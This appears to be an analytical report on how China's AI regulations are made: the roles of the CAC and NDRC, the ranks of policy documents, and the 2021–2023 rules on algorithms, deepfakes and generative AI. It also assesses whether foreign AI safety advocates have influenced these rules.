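# What Shapes Chinese AI Regulation, and Whether Outside Safety Advocates Influence It

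## How AI policy is made in China, and how influence on it can be shown

China governs AI through many separate rules rather than a single law. Since 2021 its regulators have issued rules or guidance on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, chatbots, AI companions and AI agents, and in October 2026 the government proposed export controls on the country's strongest models. Over the same period, a loose community of people outside China, most of them American or British, has argued that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and has tried to change policy to reduce that risk. Researchers disagree about whether these outside safety advocates have affected Chinese policy, or could. Judging this requires knowing who writes the rules in Beijing, which documents are binding, and what would count as evidence of foreign influence.

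### Who makes the rules

The Communist Party and the government run in parallel, with the party on top. The Politburo, and above all its Standing Committee, sets political direction, and the State Council, the cabinet, runs the government. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, writes in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that almost all the AI regulations have come from the tier below, which includes the ministries, the internet regulator and the planning commission. The State Council has issued the big development plans, such as the 2017 AI plan and the 2025 "AI+" initiative to spread the technology through the economy.

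The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, is the lead author and enforcer of most binding AI rules. It is also the office of a party commission under Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff, and its director is a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department, as Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes. The CAC's main concern has been "content security", meaning that AI should not disrupt existing controls on what people read and post. Since about 2024 it has also addressed psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of AI agents. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee under the CAC, does much of this newer work and publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of risks and countermeasures.

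The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, wants economic growth. Its officials said in November 2026 that wider use of AI should foster new drivers of growth, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026). After ChatGPT exposed China's AI gap with the United States, the leadership apparently also asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across ministries. Since mid-2023, the NDRC has been the second signatory on key regulations.

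Three ministries are relevant here. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) wants AI used in factories and products. It co-signs the CAC's rules and does technical staff work, much of it through its think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) wants to strengthen Chinese science and reduce dependence on foreign "chokepoint" technologies. It led early work on AI ethics but has had little part in domestic regulation since a 2023 reorganisation. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs export controls and other trade tools, though the NDRC and other higher-ranking bodies can intervene in cases involving strategic technology.

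This layout is awkward for outsiders seeking influence. Sheehan observes that the people best placed to talk to Americans often hold little power in the system, while those with power often lack both the experience and the inclination to engage abroad. He also warns that parts of his account are informed speculation, because outsiders see little of the system's internal turf wars.

### What each kind of document is worth

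The Chinese policy documents that foreign readers see in translation have similar titles but very different legal force. The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) places laws below the Constitution but above the State Council's administrative regulations, which outrank the rules of individual departments. It does not rank standards, frameworks or speeches.

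| Document | Issued by | Force | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding, highest below the Constitution | No dedicated national law as of November 2026 |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Binding, below laws | Almost all AI rules sit lower |
| Departmental rule, often titled "measures" or "provisions" | CAC or ministries, often jointly | Binding, below both of the above | 2021 provisions on recommendation algorithms |
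| Mandatory national standard | State standards authorities | Companies must comply | 2025 standard on labelling AI-generated content |
| Recommended national standard | State standards authorities, with committees such as TC260 drafting | Voluntary on paper | 2025 requirements for generative AI services |
| Framework | TC260 | Technical guidance | AI Safety Governance Framework |
| Speech | A leader | No legal force, considerable political weight | Xi's 2018 remarks on AI |

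China had no unified national AI law on 4 November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), although the NDRC had just promised to speed up work on one. Scholars have written complete draft laws, which foreign analysts read closely, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that these have no legal effect. The same guide describes the existing regime as mostly "administrative measures" from the CAC and other authorities. These are departmental rules, such as the 2023 measures on generative AI, and they rank one level below the State Council's administrative regulations, despite the similar English name.

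Two limits on departments shape these texts. Departments may not add to the obligations of citizens or companies without a basis in a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order. When a matter falls to several departments, they must either ask the State Council for a regulation or issue a rule jointly, which helps explain the long lists of signatories.

A document's legal rank is a poor guide to its practical force, though. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) explains that a model must be filed with the CAC and meet its standards before it can launch legally in China. A "recommended" standard can therefore bind a company that wants to stay in business. No ministry will write a rule that contradicts a speech by Xi, even though the speech has no legal force. The "opinions" that agencies issue to steer later rulemaking fall between standards and speeches. Trivium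 China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes one on AI agents that promotes both faster development and stronger security.

When a foreign idea appears in a Chinese document, the kind of document matters a good deal. Drafters can easily add a paragraph on loss of control (AI that its developers or users can no longer stop or correct) to a framework, whereas a testing requirement in a departmental rule costs companies money and gives an agency work to do.

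### From the delivery riders to a regulation

Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, describes the path from problem to regulation as a "policy funnel" with four layers: real-world conditions, the ideology of Xi and the party, a "world of ideas" where experts and lobbyists argue, and the bureaucracy. He developed this model by working backward from the finished regulations, breaking them into terms and requirements and searching for where each had first appeared. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) traces one of the clearest examples back to food delivery riders.

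The real-world problem was that platform algorithms dictated riders' routes and delivery times in ways that exploited and endangered them. Whether such a grievance becomes a matter for the state depends on the second layer, the party's view of what counts as a problem. The party had distrusted recommendation algorithms since 2017, when news apps such as ByteDance's Toutiao began choosing stories for readers and so weakened the party's control over the public agenda. By 2021 the authorities were also cracking down on large technology platforms. Both concerns probably made the party more receptive to a complaint about platform algorithms.

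A magazine article based on Chinese labour sociologists' research on delivery riders went viral in 2020 and set off a public outcry. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) was then working on a regulation of recommendation algorithms, aimed chiefly at online content, which gave officials a way to address the issue. Within a year of the outcry, the draft included provisions on algorithmic scheduling. The CAC published the draft alone on 27 August 2021, but the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Ministry of Public Security and the market regulator also signed the final version of 31 December. Since 1 March 2022, companies have had to protect fair pay and adequate rest for workers whose schedules an algorithm sets.

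This history shows where foreigners could have influenced the rules, though none of it required them. A foreign product can prompt regulation, as ChatGPT did for the generative AI rules. Foreigners have the most room for influence in the world of ideas. Chinese academics, journalists, companies and even state media followed foreign debates throughout, on subjects ranging from New York City's transparency requirements for algorithms to a deepfake video by BuzzFeed. Chinese policy analysts had hoped to learn from the European Union's AI Act too, but it moved too slowly to help them. Foreign ideas can also reach the last layer indirectly, because the CAC borrows experts from think tanks under other ministries when it drafts rules. The ideological layer is not comparably open, because few participants will argue against Xi's expressed wishes, wherever the argument comes from. An outside idea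 therefore nearly always needs someone in China to promote it.

Sources disagree about how much academics and think tanks can influence policy. Sheehan finds the debates over AI unusually open by Chinese standards. He traces provisions in the rules to academics and think tanks rather than to Xi, who he says sets the direction and leaves the details to others. *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, from the newsletter Geopolitechs, is more skeptical, and says that by September 2025 many academic discussions seemed to have limited influence on actual policymaking. Sheehan's evidence comes from an earlier period, the first wave of rules, when the subject was new and no ministry had a settled position to defend. Outside experts may have had less room to influence policy since then. Sheehan also concedes that his funnel model is a simplification,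 since issues move back and forth between its layers and the process is often ad hoc.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". In English, "AI safety" suggests preventing accidents and loss of human control, while "AI security" suggests protection from hostile people. In Chinese official usage, security also includes protecting the political order. A translator's choice between the two words can make a text seem to agree with foreign safety advocates or to have nothing to do with them.

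In 2018, Xi called for AI to be "*anquan*, reliable and controllable." *Anquan* can mean either "safe" or "secure." In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) interprets the context as pointing to national security and sovereign control over the technology, though with *anquan* translated as "safe," the phrase could be read as a summary of Western research on controlling advanced AI. Official English versions do not settle which meaning is intended. The first AI Safety Governance Framework, which SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2025) reproduces in English, has "safety" in its title but commits to "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security" in its first principle.

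The context in which the party uses *anquan* is better evidence of what it means by the word. In July 2024 the party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for years ahead, called for a system to supervise AI *anquan*. The official translation, "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", could describe a general aspiration, but Sheehan's more literal one, "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", could describe a regulatory regime. The clause appears in a passage on public security, near disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosafety, while the content of generative AI comes up in a different section. Sheehan concludes from this that the leadership had large-scale threats to the public in mind. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the leadership was concerned about loss of control. An official explainer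 mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms, and only a later article in the *People's Daily* came close to discussing the risks of the most advanced models.

The same method gives a very different result for the 2025 standard on generative AI services. China Media Project counts 31 "safety and security" risks in it, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and refresh it every month. In a set of sample questions that one of the drafting bodies helped write, advocacy of human rights can count as a threat to state power. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated an earlier version and found that it also covered risks familiar in other countries, such as algorithmic bias and leaks of personal data, and included instructions on how models should answer questions about China's political system.

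China Media Project uses this standard to argue that Western observers, including Sheehan, imagine a convergence on safety that has not happened. The standard does show that the CAC's routine tests put politics first, but it does not refute Sheehan's reading of the plenum, which rests on a text from a different body. Each use of *anquan* has to be checked separately, by looking at which risks the document lists, in what order, and what appears next to them.

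### What else could explain a rule

Anyone crediting foreigners with a Chinese rule first has to consider the domestic forces that could have produced it. Of these, the government's desire to control information, and through it social order, has the strongest evidence behind it. Sheehan calls it the overriding goal of the early regulations. The choice of first targets supports him, since a government worried mainly about runaway AI would probably not have started with news feeds.

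The goal of economic growth often conflicts with the goal of control. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue that the two have competed in cycles since 2017, with leaders tightening regulation when they are confident in China's technological and economic position and loosening it when they are worried. These cycles could also explain a change in strictness that follows a foreign warning.

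National security and the rivalry with the United States are harder to classify, because they can be reasons for more regulation or for less. Fear of falling behind discourages burdens on Chinese developers, and officials often say that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. But the rivalry can also justify restricting foreign access to strong models.

Incidents and public opinion produced the rider provisions, and both still influence policy. According to Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, worry about unemployment has risen sharply over two years among ordinary people and policy advisers, and the party is now concerned about this anxiety as well as unemployment itself.

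Of the factors that drive Chinese AI policy, expert concern is the one outside advocates most hope to influence. Chinese academics sit on the government's advisory bodies and often have more influence there than American academics have in the United States, while company executives have less. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) treated the second version of TC260's Framework, released that year, as a comprehensive account of how technical experts and policy advisers in China understand AI risk. Expert opinion has both domestic and international sources, so showing that experts shaped a policy doesn't establish where they got their ideas.

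International standing is another motive. Sheehan rates global leadership in regulation as a "nice-to-have" in the early rules, and points out that China's first regulation on algorithms does not contain the term "artificial intelligence". The motive is stronger in diplomacy. Chinese officials have repeatedly worried about being excluded from international regimes, which gives them a reason to attend meetings and sign declarations whatever they think of the risks of AI.

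### Four tests of influence

Timing is the easiest test to apply, and it works best for ruling out claims of influence. A foreign argument can only have shaped a Chinese text if it reached China before the drafters finished. The government signed the deepfake rules on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so nothing in them can be a response to the debate that ChatGPT started. Passing the test proves little, because a striking new model can prompt a foreign open letter in one month and a Chinese draft in the next without either affecting the other.

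Borrowed wording is stronger evidence, provided that researchers look for the nearest source rather than the most famous one. In October 2023, Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative called for keeping AI always under human control, a central theme of foreign safety advocates. But an expert committee under MOST had put almost the same phrase into its ethical norms in September 2021, so the immediate source was Chinese. The phrase may have an earlier foreign origin, but showing this would take separate evidence linking foreign texts to the committee. The comparison also has to use the Chinese originals, since a translator who knows the English literature can introduce a resemblance that the originals lack.

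The third test is whether named people took part in the foreign discussion and also worked on the Chinese document. Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University, chaired the committee behind the 2021 norms and in 2023 co-wrote a paper on extreme AI risks with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's founders. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists him among the "policy entrepreneurs" behind the Chinese AI safety association CnAISDA, meaning people who use their reputation and contacts to get an issue onto the government's agenda. Taking part shows that someone had access, but not that they changed the result. China Media Project found that two scientists who had co-written a paper on international AI safety with Western researchers contributed to the 2025 generative AI standard, yet political content still headed the standard's list of risks. The foreign work must also predate the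 Chinese document, so Xue's 2023 paper cannot have shaped the 2021 norms.

The hardest test is whether a domestic motive alone would have produced the same text. For the riders, it plainly would have. For China's signature on the Bletchley Declaration, the statement on frontier AI risk from Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Sheehan could not separate real concern from a wish to stay included in international discussions, since the declaration imposed no new requirements on signatories. The best evidence of outside influence is a feature that no domestic interest needed, such as an odd category, an unusual threshold, or a duty that takes an agency effort and brings it no benefit. The test has to cover the text as well as the decision to regulate, because Beijing might have regulated anyway but taken the form of its rule from abroad, which would be a narrower kind of influence.

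### What the public record leaves out

These tests depend on documents, and the most useful ones are secret. Ministries do not publish their internal debates or successive versions of a draft. Even basic facts about organisation may not be public. The leadership never announced the NDRC's coordinating role in AI policy, and Sheehan has heard, but cannot confirm, that an NDRC vice-chair leads a cross-government working group.

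Public consultations let readers compare a draft with the final version and see what changed, but usually not who asked for the change. The National People's Congress requires at least 30 days of public comment on draft laws, unless its leaders decide otherwise. It must also announce information about the opinions received, but it does not have to publish the submissions. By statute, the State Council may exempt its own draft regulations from publication, and it sets the procedure for departmental rules, where most AI regulation happens. In a recent consultation, the National Data Administration, an agency under the NDRC, opened a draft policy on data for AI to comment from 26 November to 6 December 2026. *国家データ局、AI向けデータ利用のルール整備へ意見募集* (2026), a notice from the law firm Kangxin, says commenters had to send an email with their name, organisation and contact details.

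The lack of a visible trace is therefore weak evidence that outsiders had no influence. An official may have read a translated essay, or heard its argument from a Chinese professor who had met the author, without leaving a record. Drafters also have little reason to credit a foreign source, especially an American one, and may prefer to cite a speech by Xi that supports the same position. But this secrecy is not evidence of influence either. If the evidence can be followed into a ministry but no further, an advocate's claim that a meeting in Beijing changed a rule is unproven, and so is a sceptic's claim that it did not.

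## The rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots, 2021–2023

China's three founding AI rules each followed a product that disrupted control of information: a news app, a face-swapping video and ChatGPT. The second and third rules each reused parts of the one before. The third, on generative AI, is the most informative about how such rules are made, because the CAC published a strict draft in April 2023 and had to accept a much milder text three months later.

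### A news app without an editor

ByteDance, the company that later created TikTok, launched Toutiao in 2012, and by 2016 it was China's most popular news app. In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine *Caijing* that Toutiao was a neutral platform that should not teach its users values and did not need an editor-in-chief. Earlier that year Xi had demanded that official media serve the party. The *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, soon responded, without naming Toutiao, that editors-in-chief were needed even more in an age of algorithms.

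Sheehan argues that the party's real difficulty with Toutiao was assigning responsibility. The party had always been able to hold a person accountable for featuring a story, even at private outlets and websites, but Toutiao let software decide which stories to feature. Other Chinese platforms shared the app's problems with vulgar posts, copyright and dubious medical advertisements.

The authorities began by punishing the company. The *People's Daily* website published attacks on recommendation algorithms on three consecutive days in September 2017. That December the CAC's Beijing office summoned Toutiao's managers, who then replaced the app's default feed of social news with one that promoted the party's messages. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. That month the broadcasting regulator also permanently banned another ByteDance app, which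 people used to share jokes, and Zhang apologised in public.

Writing a general rule took longer, partly because the CAC knew little about the technology. In early 2019 it asked an industry alliance, led in practice by the think tank CAICT, to set up a committee on AI and online content. The committee drafted a pledge for companies and a set of technical requirements, which the alliance turned into a certificate for news services. In December 2019 the CAC issued a broad rule on online content, telling platforms to promote "positive" material and to adjust their lists of trending topics by hand. A year later the party's Central Committee put recommendation algorithms and deepfakes on its list of legal issues to settle by 2025. Sheehan credits the CAC with getting them onto the list.

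By the time the CAC published its draft in August 2021, the rule also addressed other people's complaints. The delivery riders' complaint is the best documented, and advisers to the drafters told Sheehan that the magazine article about the riders prompted its inclusion. Online shops had also been using algorithms to charge customers different prices, so the rule bans "unreasonable" differences. It forbids algorithms that lead users into addiction or overspending, and it lets people switch recommendations off or demand an explanation when an algorithm seriously affects their rights. A ban on using algorithms to stifle competition appeared only in the final version, which the market regulator co-signed. Sheehan thinks the regulator probably asked for the ban.

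While officials wrote protections for the riders, the state was less willing to let them organise, and police often detained the leaders of their strikes. The companies responded to the rule. Meituan, one of the two dominant delivery platforms, says its algorithm now makes four estimates of the delivery time and uses the longest. Sheehan cites anecdotal evidence that the work is still gruelling and precarious.

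### From "deepfake" to "deep synthesis"

The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user who, in late 2017, put famous actresses' faces onto performers in pornographic films. China had a deepfake scandal in February 2019, when someone calling himself "Face Change Bro" posted a clip from a 1994 television drama with one actress's face replaced by another's. The video spread at once and started arguments about copyright and consent, and he took it down within two days. In April, a legislative subcommittee announced changes to the civil code forbidding the use of information technology to fabricate someone's likeness. It said "some ministries" had asked it to deal with face-swapping.

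Zao, an app that let anyone swap faces, appeared that August and within days was the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store. Critics warned about privacy and misinformation. In November the CAC and two other agencies banned using deep learning to make fake news and required conspicuous labels on false audio and video. Sheehan thinks the rule was probably a hurried response to the outcry over Zao. It was vague about which applications it covered and how the labels should work. Meanwhile, the CAICT-led committee was studying the problem more slowly, collecting examples of software for making and detecting deepfakes and drafting methods for evaluating the detectors.

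The term "deep synthesis" in the final rule's name came from Tencent. The company owns WeChat and large games and video businesses, so it had good reason to fear a crackdown on everything that AI could generate. In May 2020, its research institute published a report that called "deepfake" an unscientific term and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. The institute acknowledged the risks of fraud and election interference but asked governments for tolerance and prudence. Chinese state media had never used the term before the report, but by January 2022 it was in the title of the CAC's draft.

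Tencent's report may also have worked against the company by broadening the rule. Regulators had been worried mainly about face-swapping, but the report described many other uses, including generated text, to show how useful the technology could be. The final rule covers text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. Sheehan leaves open whether the CAC had planned such a broad scope anyway.

The rule took effect on 10 January 2023. Providers must check what users ask for and what the system produces, watermark all generated content, and add a visible label to any that might mislead the public. They must also remind users to get consent before editing another person's face or voice. The rule technically covered ChatGPT, but its drafters had not foreseen how capable or popular such chatbots would become.

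### The generative AI rule, before and after

Chinese officials reacted to ChatGPT within weeks. By February 2023 they had told Tencent and the payments company Ant Group to keep it off their platforms, according to Zhang's *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?* describes Chinese companies scrambling to offer similar products when the CAC published its draft rules for generative AI on 11 April. The CAC and six other agencies issued the interim measures on 10 July, which took effect on 15 August.

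The table compares the draft, as translated in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), with the final text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

| Subject | April draft | Interim measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI products and serving the public in mainland China | Serving the public; organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public are exempt |
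| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable |
| Political content | Output must reflect "core socialist values" and contain nothing that may upset the economic or social order | Providers and users must uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that laws and regulations prohibit |
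| Assessment and filing | All services, before they open to the public | Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Banned output | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months to stop it recurring | Stop it, remove it, correct the model and report it; no deadline for retraining |
| Over-reliance and addiction | Protect all users | Protect minors |
| User data | No profiling of users from what they type | No such ban |
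| The rule's own penalties | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan; suspension or termination of service | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension of service |

The changes on data and accuracy were probably the most valuable to developers. Chatbots sometimes generate false information, and no company knew how to guarantee that all of a model's output or training data was true. *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, by the legal researchers Sun and Zeng, describes a shift from judging the result to judging the provider's conduct. A company that takes reasonable precautions can now comply even if its chatbot gets a fact wrong.

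The political clause changed little between the draft and the final version. The final version drops the catch-all ban on content that might upset the economic or social order, but it adds a ban on content that harms "the nation's image" and extends the duty to users. Those who lobbied against the draft seem to have won no substantial concessions on censorship.

How much companies gained on scope depends on how the draft is translated. Zhang treats the exemption for research and internal use as a large concession. But Sun and Zeng, in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, call the usual English translation of the draft misleading. In that translation, research and development alone is enough for the rule to apply, whereas they read the Chinese as covering only those who also serve the public. The Chinese wording supports their reading, so the final text made an existing limit explicit.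 This was still useful because the draft had not defined "the public", and a company that licensed a model to a single client for internal use could not tell whether the rule applied.

The penalties also changed less than they appear to have. The largest fine in the draft was worth less than $15,000, which is trivial for a major AI company, and offenders still face penalties under the laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. The final version kept the threat of suspension, which matters far more to a business. The rule may even have become stricter in one respect. Sun and Zeng read the final version as requiring companies under inspection to hand over training data and algorithms, while the draft required only descriptions.

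### Who argued for the softer version

Sun and Zeng attribute several of the changes to industry and legal experts. They name Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime, YITU, Megvii and CloudWalk, along with research institutes affiliated with MIIT and other authorities. Their evidence is the match between public statements and the revised text, so they say only that this feedback "appears" to have had an effect. Some matches are close. Seven Chinese scholars proposed limiting the security assessment to services that really could sway public opinion, and the final rule does so. Industry representatives and lawyers doubted that anyone could verify data taken from the open internet, and the requirement to verify it became a duty to make an effort. In The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* (2026), Alice Zhu, a lawyer who has represented Alibaba, also says that influential technology companies have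 changed policies at the draft stage.

The companies had allies inside the government. Zhang sees the final text as a compromise after intense negotiations between the CAC and other authorities, in which those who wanted to develop AI gained the advantage. The changes from the draft fit this account. The CAC had issued the draft alone, but the NDRC and the science and industry ministries also signed the final version, which added articles promising "tolerant and cautious" regulation and support for chips, data and computing power. MERICS (2023), a German research institute on China, likewise concluded that the CAC "had to back down".

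The weak economy strengthened their case. Youth unemployment passed 20 percent in June 2023, and a crackdown on technology companies between 2020 and 2022 had cut their market value by more than a trillion dollars. Investors were particularly wary of the CAC. American restrictions on chip exports gave Beijing another reason not to burden Chinese developers. Zhang therefore reads the measures as a signal to investors, regulators and courts that the state wanted the industry to grow.

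The legal scholar Zhang Linghan defended the change in *Caijing* on 14 July, after the final text had come out, using the familiar argument that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. Her article shows how supporters justified the softer rule, but not what persuaded the officials who wrote it.

The New York Times estimates that the draft would have set Chinese companies back by months. Early Chinese models built on open models such as Meta's Llama, whose training data included Reddit and Wikipedia, which carry material that China censors. The draft required a model's output to reflect socialist values, a requirement the newspaper wrongly describes as covering training data. But the draft also required companies to guarantee the truth and objectivity of all data, which could have ruled out much of the same material. Zhang adds that developers no longer had to retrain an expensive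 model within three months of each violation, and that smaller firms whose services had little public influence no longer needed a security assessment.

Bargaining continued after the measures took effect. The first draft of the technical standard for generative AI called for developers to keep a blacklist of data sources excluded from training. Later drafts dropped the blacklist, according to *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs* in ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding.

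### How filing and security assessment work

The 2021 rule created a registry that, on paper, records algorithms but does not license them. China keeps similar registers of construction projects, books and websites. A company whose algorithm could influence public opinion or mobilise people must file within ten working days of starting the service. The filing includes the algorithm's name, type and use, along with the company's own report on the algorithm's security.

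Sheehan found that the CAC's user manual for the registry also requires companies to say whether their input data include biometric or identity information, and to list every dataset, open-source or their own, on which they trained the algorithm. The public sees only a short, non-technical description. At first, officials could do little with the rest of the information. At one meeting with the CAC, ByteDance staff had to explain their algorithms through metaphors.

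With generative AI, the registry became something close to a licensing system. The 2023 measures mostly repeated the existing duties to assess and file, but regulators began accepting a filing only once they were satisfied with the model. Until then, the company and the CAC went back and forth, and the model could not launch.

In October 2023 a standards body published draft tests for this stage. The draft required that less than 4 percent of each training dataset be objectionable, and that a model give acceptable answers to more than 90 percent of sensitive prompts, on topics such as ideology, politics, race and gender. It also limited how often a model could refuse such prompts, so that a developer could not pass by having the model refuse everything. The 2025 standard, with its bank of test questions, now sets the detailed requirements.

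Eleven companies had reportedly completed filings and received approval by 4 September 2023, less than three weeks after the measures took effect. Sun and Zeng caution that some may have filed voluntarily. Services that skipped the process risked losing access to the market. Apple removed more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store in the summer of 2023, and in July 2024 regulators in Chongqing ordered two websites to stop offering generative AI that they had neither assessed nor filed. Services still face this risk after approval. When the developer Zhipu prepared to list its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, it warned investors that it could not be sure regulators would always find it compliant.

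### Labels and enforcement campaigns

China has since expanded the watermarking duty in the deepfake rule into a separate regulation. The CAC issued labelling measures in March 2025, which took effect on 1 September. Generated content must carry both a visible label, such as a watermark stating that AI made it, and a metadata label identifying the provider and the item, according to a review of that year's developments on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles. Social media and video platforms must check the metadata and mark content that is, or seems to be, AI-generated.

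The rule has a large exception that lets a company give a user content without the visible label, such as an advertising poster, if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it and the company keeps a record for at least six months. Courts have begun to treat labelling as part of a platform's duty of care. The Guangzhou Internet Court held an AI platform liable for infringement partly because the platform had not labelled its output.

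Much of the enforcement comes in campaigns called *Qinglang* ("clear and bright"). One that began in November 2024 targeted feeds that keep showing people similar content, manipulated rankings, unfair treatment of gig workers and price discrimination. The 2021 rule had already addressed all of these, which suggests that it had not stopped them. A second campaign, in 2025, first targeted unfiled models and poor control of training data, then people who used AI for rumours, pornography, impersonation and fake accounts.

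By June 2025, platforms supervised by Shanghai's internet regulator had blocked or deleted more than 820,000 items, acted against more than 1,400 accounts and taken down more than 2,700 AI agents. These are the authorities' own totals, and they do not show how much illegal material remained. The known penalties were mainly for content and missing filings. When the Mondaq review appeared, no one had been penalized for breaching the duty to explain recommendation algorithms to the public, although several companies published explanations in August 2025 under the guidance of Beijing's regulator.

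### Foreign ideas in the three rules

Almost every early article on deepfakes in Chinese state media cited American research, including a detection project run by the Pentagon's research agency and an explainer from the Carnegie Endowment. The sociologists who studied delivery riders built on American work about algorithms and culture. Tencent's report surveyed legislative proposals in the United States and Europe. According to Zhang, the Cambridge Analytica scandal, over the use of Facebook data in political campaigns, made Chinese officials more alert to how algorithms could affect political opinion.

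The algorithm registry is the closest thing in these rules to a traceable foreign borrowing. During the CAC's consultations, one expert cited New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use. Both systems publish plain descriptions of what each algorithm does, which earlier Chinese registers had not done, although New York's covers government agencies and China's covers companies. But a Chinese legal scholar, Liu Deliang, had called for an algorithm registry in 2016, after a student died following bogus treatment he had found through a Baidu advertisement. Given its habit of registering things, China would probably have created a registry anyway, and New York's directory may at most have influenced its form.

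European law is a less likely influence. The EU's AI Act requires machine-readable labels on generated content, much as China's 2025 measures do, but China had required labels on deepfakes since 2019, well before the Act became law. Sun and Zeng observe that Chinese policy discussions often include comparisons with EU and American rules, but that it is unclear how much anyone learns from these comparisons.

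None of these borrowings came from people worried about catastrophic AI risk. The Americans whom Chinese writers cited on deepfakes were concerned with privacy, fraud and disinformation. Domestic complaints and the CAC's interest in controlling content are enough to explain the text of the first two rules. The timing allows for influence on the third, because three weeks before the April draft, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published its open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. But neither the draft nor the final version mentions loss of control or mass casualties, although some foreign readers took the draft as a sign that Beijing was ready to slow AI down. A service gets extra scrutiny if it can influence public opinion, regardless of the model's capabilities. By contrast, California's AI law requires companies to plan for a system that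 escapes human control or causes many deaths.

The revisions also went against what outside safety advocates wanted, since they worry about what a powerful model might do during training and inside the company that built it, as well as after release. The interim measures expressly exclude research, development and internal use, so under this rule a Chinese company could train a model of any strength without telling the CAC, as long as it did not offer the model to the public. Zhang, who does not favor strict controls for their own sake, warns that such leniency could let regulation fall behind the technology and lead to accidents or even disasters.

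## The postponed AI law and the safety frameworks issued meanwhile

A comprehensive AI law could have covered the research and internal use that the 2023 measures on generative AI leave out. The State Council announced plans for such a law that year, but three years later the government had not published a draft. In the meantime, TC260 issued three versions of its AI Safety Governance Framework, one each September from 2024 to 2026. Each new version deals with loss of control in more detail than the one before, and none is binding.

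### Three years of plans and drafts

The National People's Congress's later legislative plans were vaguer about the law than the State Council had been, according to AI Safety in China, the newsletter of Concordia AI, an AI safety group in Beijing and Singapore. Concordia infers that a comprehensive law was still under consideration but not urgent. Legal 500 reports that AI legislation appeared in the work plans for both 2025 and 2026, but that there was no official draft.

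Legal scholars wrote drafts of their own, including one published in 2023 by a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution. According to Webster and colleagues (2023), it proposed a National AI Office to keep regulation from fragmenting and a "negative list" of AI activities that would need a permit. In DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*, a contributor from Concordia AI points to the draft's stricter rules for foundation models, which are trained on large amounts of data and have many uses. The rules would have required a yearly "social responsibility report" from an independent body made up mainly of outsiders.

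A second group was friendlier to developers. It included Zhang Linghan, the scholar who had defended the softer rule on generative AI. The draft by Zhang and Yang, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, set out when developers, providers and users would be liable for misuse, and it let companies train models on copyrighted material in most cases. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024) dates the draft to March 2024 and notes that it pays special attention to "critical AI".

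In October 2025 lawmakers instead added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. Article 20 requires the state to support AI innovation and strengthen ethical governance, risk prevention and security supervision. Legal 500 points out that this gives later AI rules the statutory basis departments need to create new obligations. But the article places no new duties on developers, and AI Safety in China describes it mainly as a policy signal.

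Zhou Hui, who had led the Academy of Social Sciences' draft, argued for a comprehensive law in a long journal essay in late 2025. He wrote that the risks of AI were too systemic for China to develop first and regulate later, and that regulating would help China shape global rules. He also cited leading AI scientists who fear that a misaligned superintelligence could threaten human survival, and proposed a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council, under strict conditions, suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk technologies. Few proposals in China come closer to what outside safety advocates want, but Zhou presented it as a step to take after a comprehensive law had passed.

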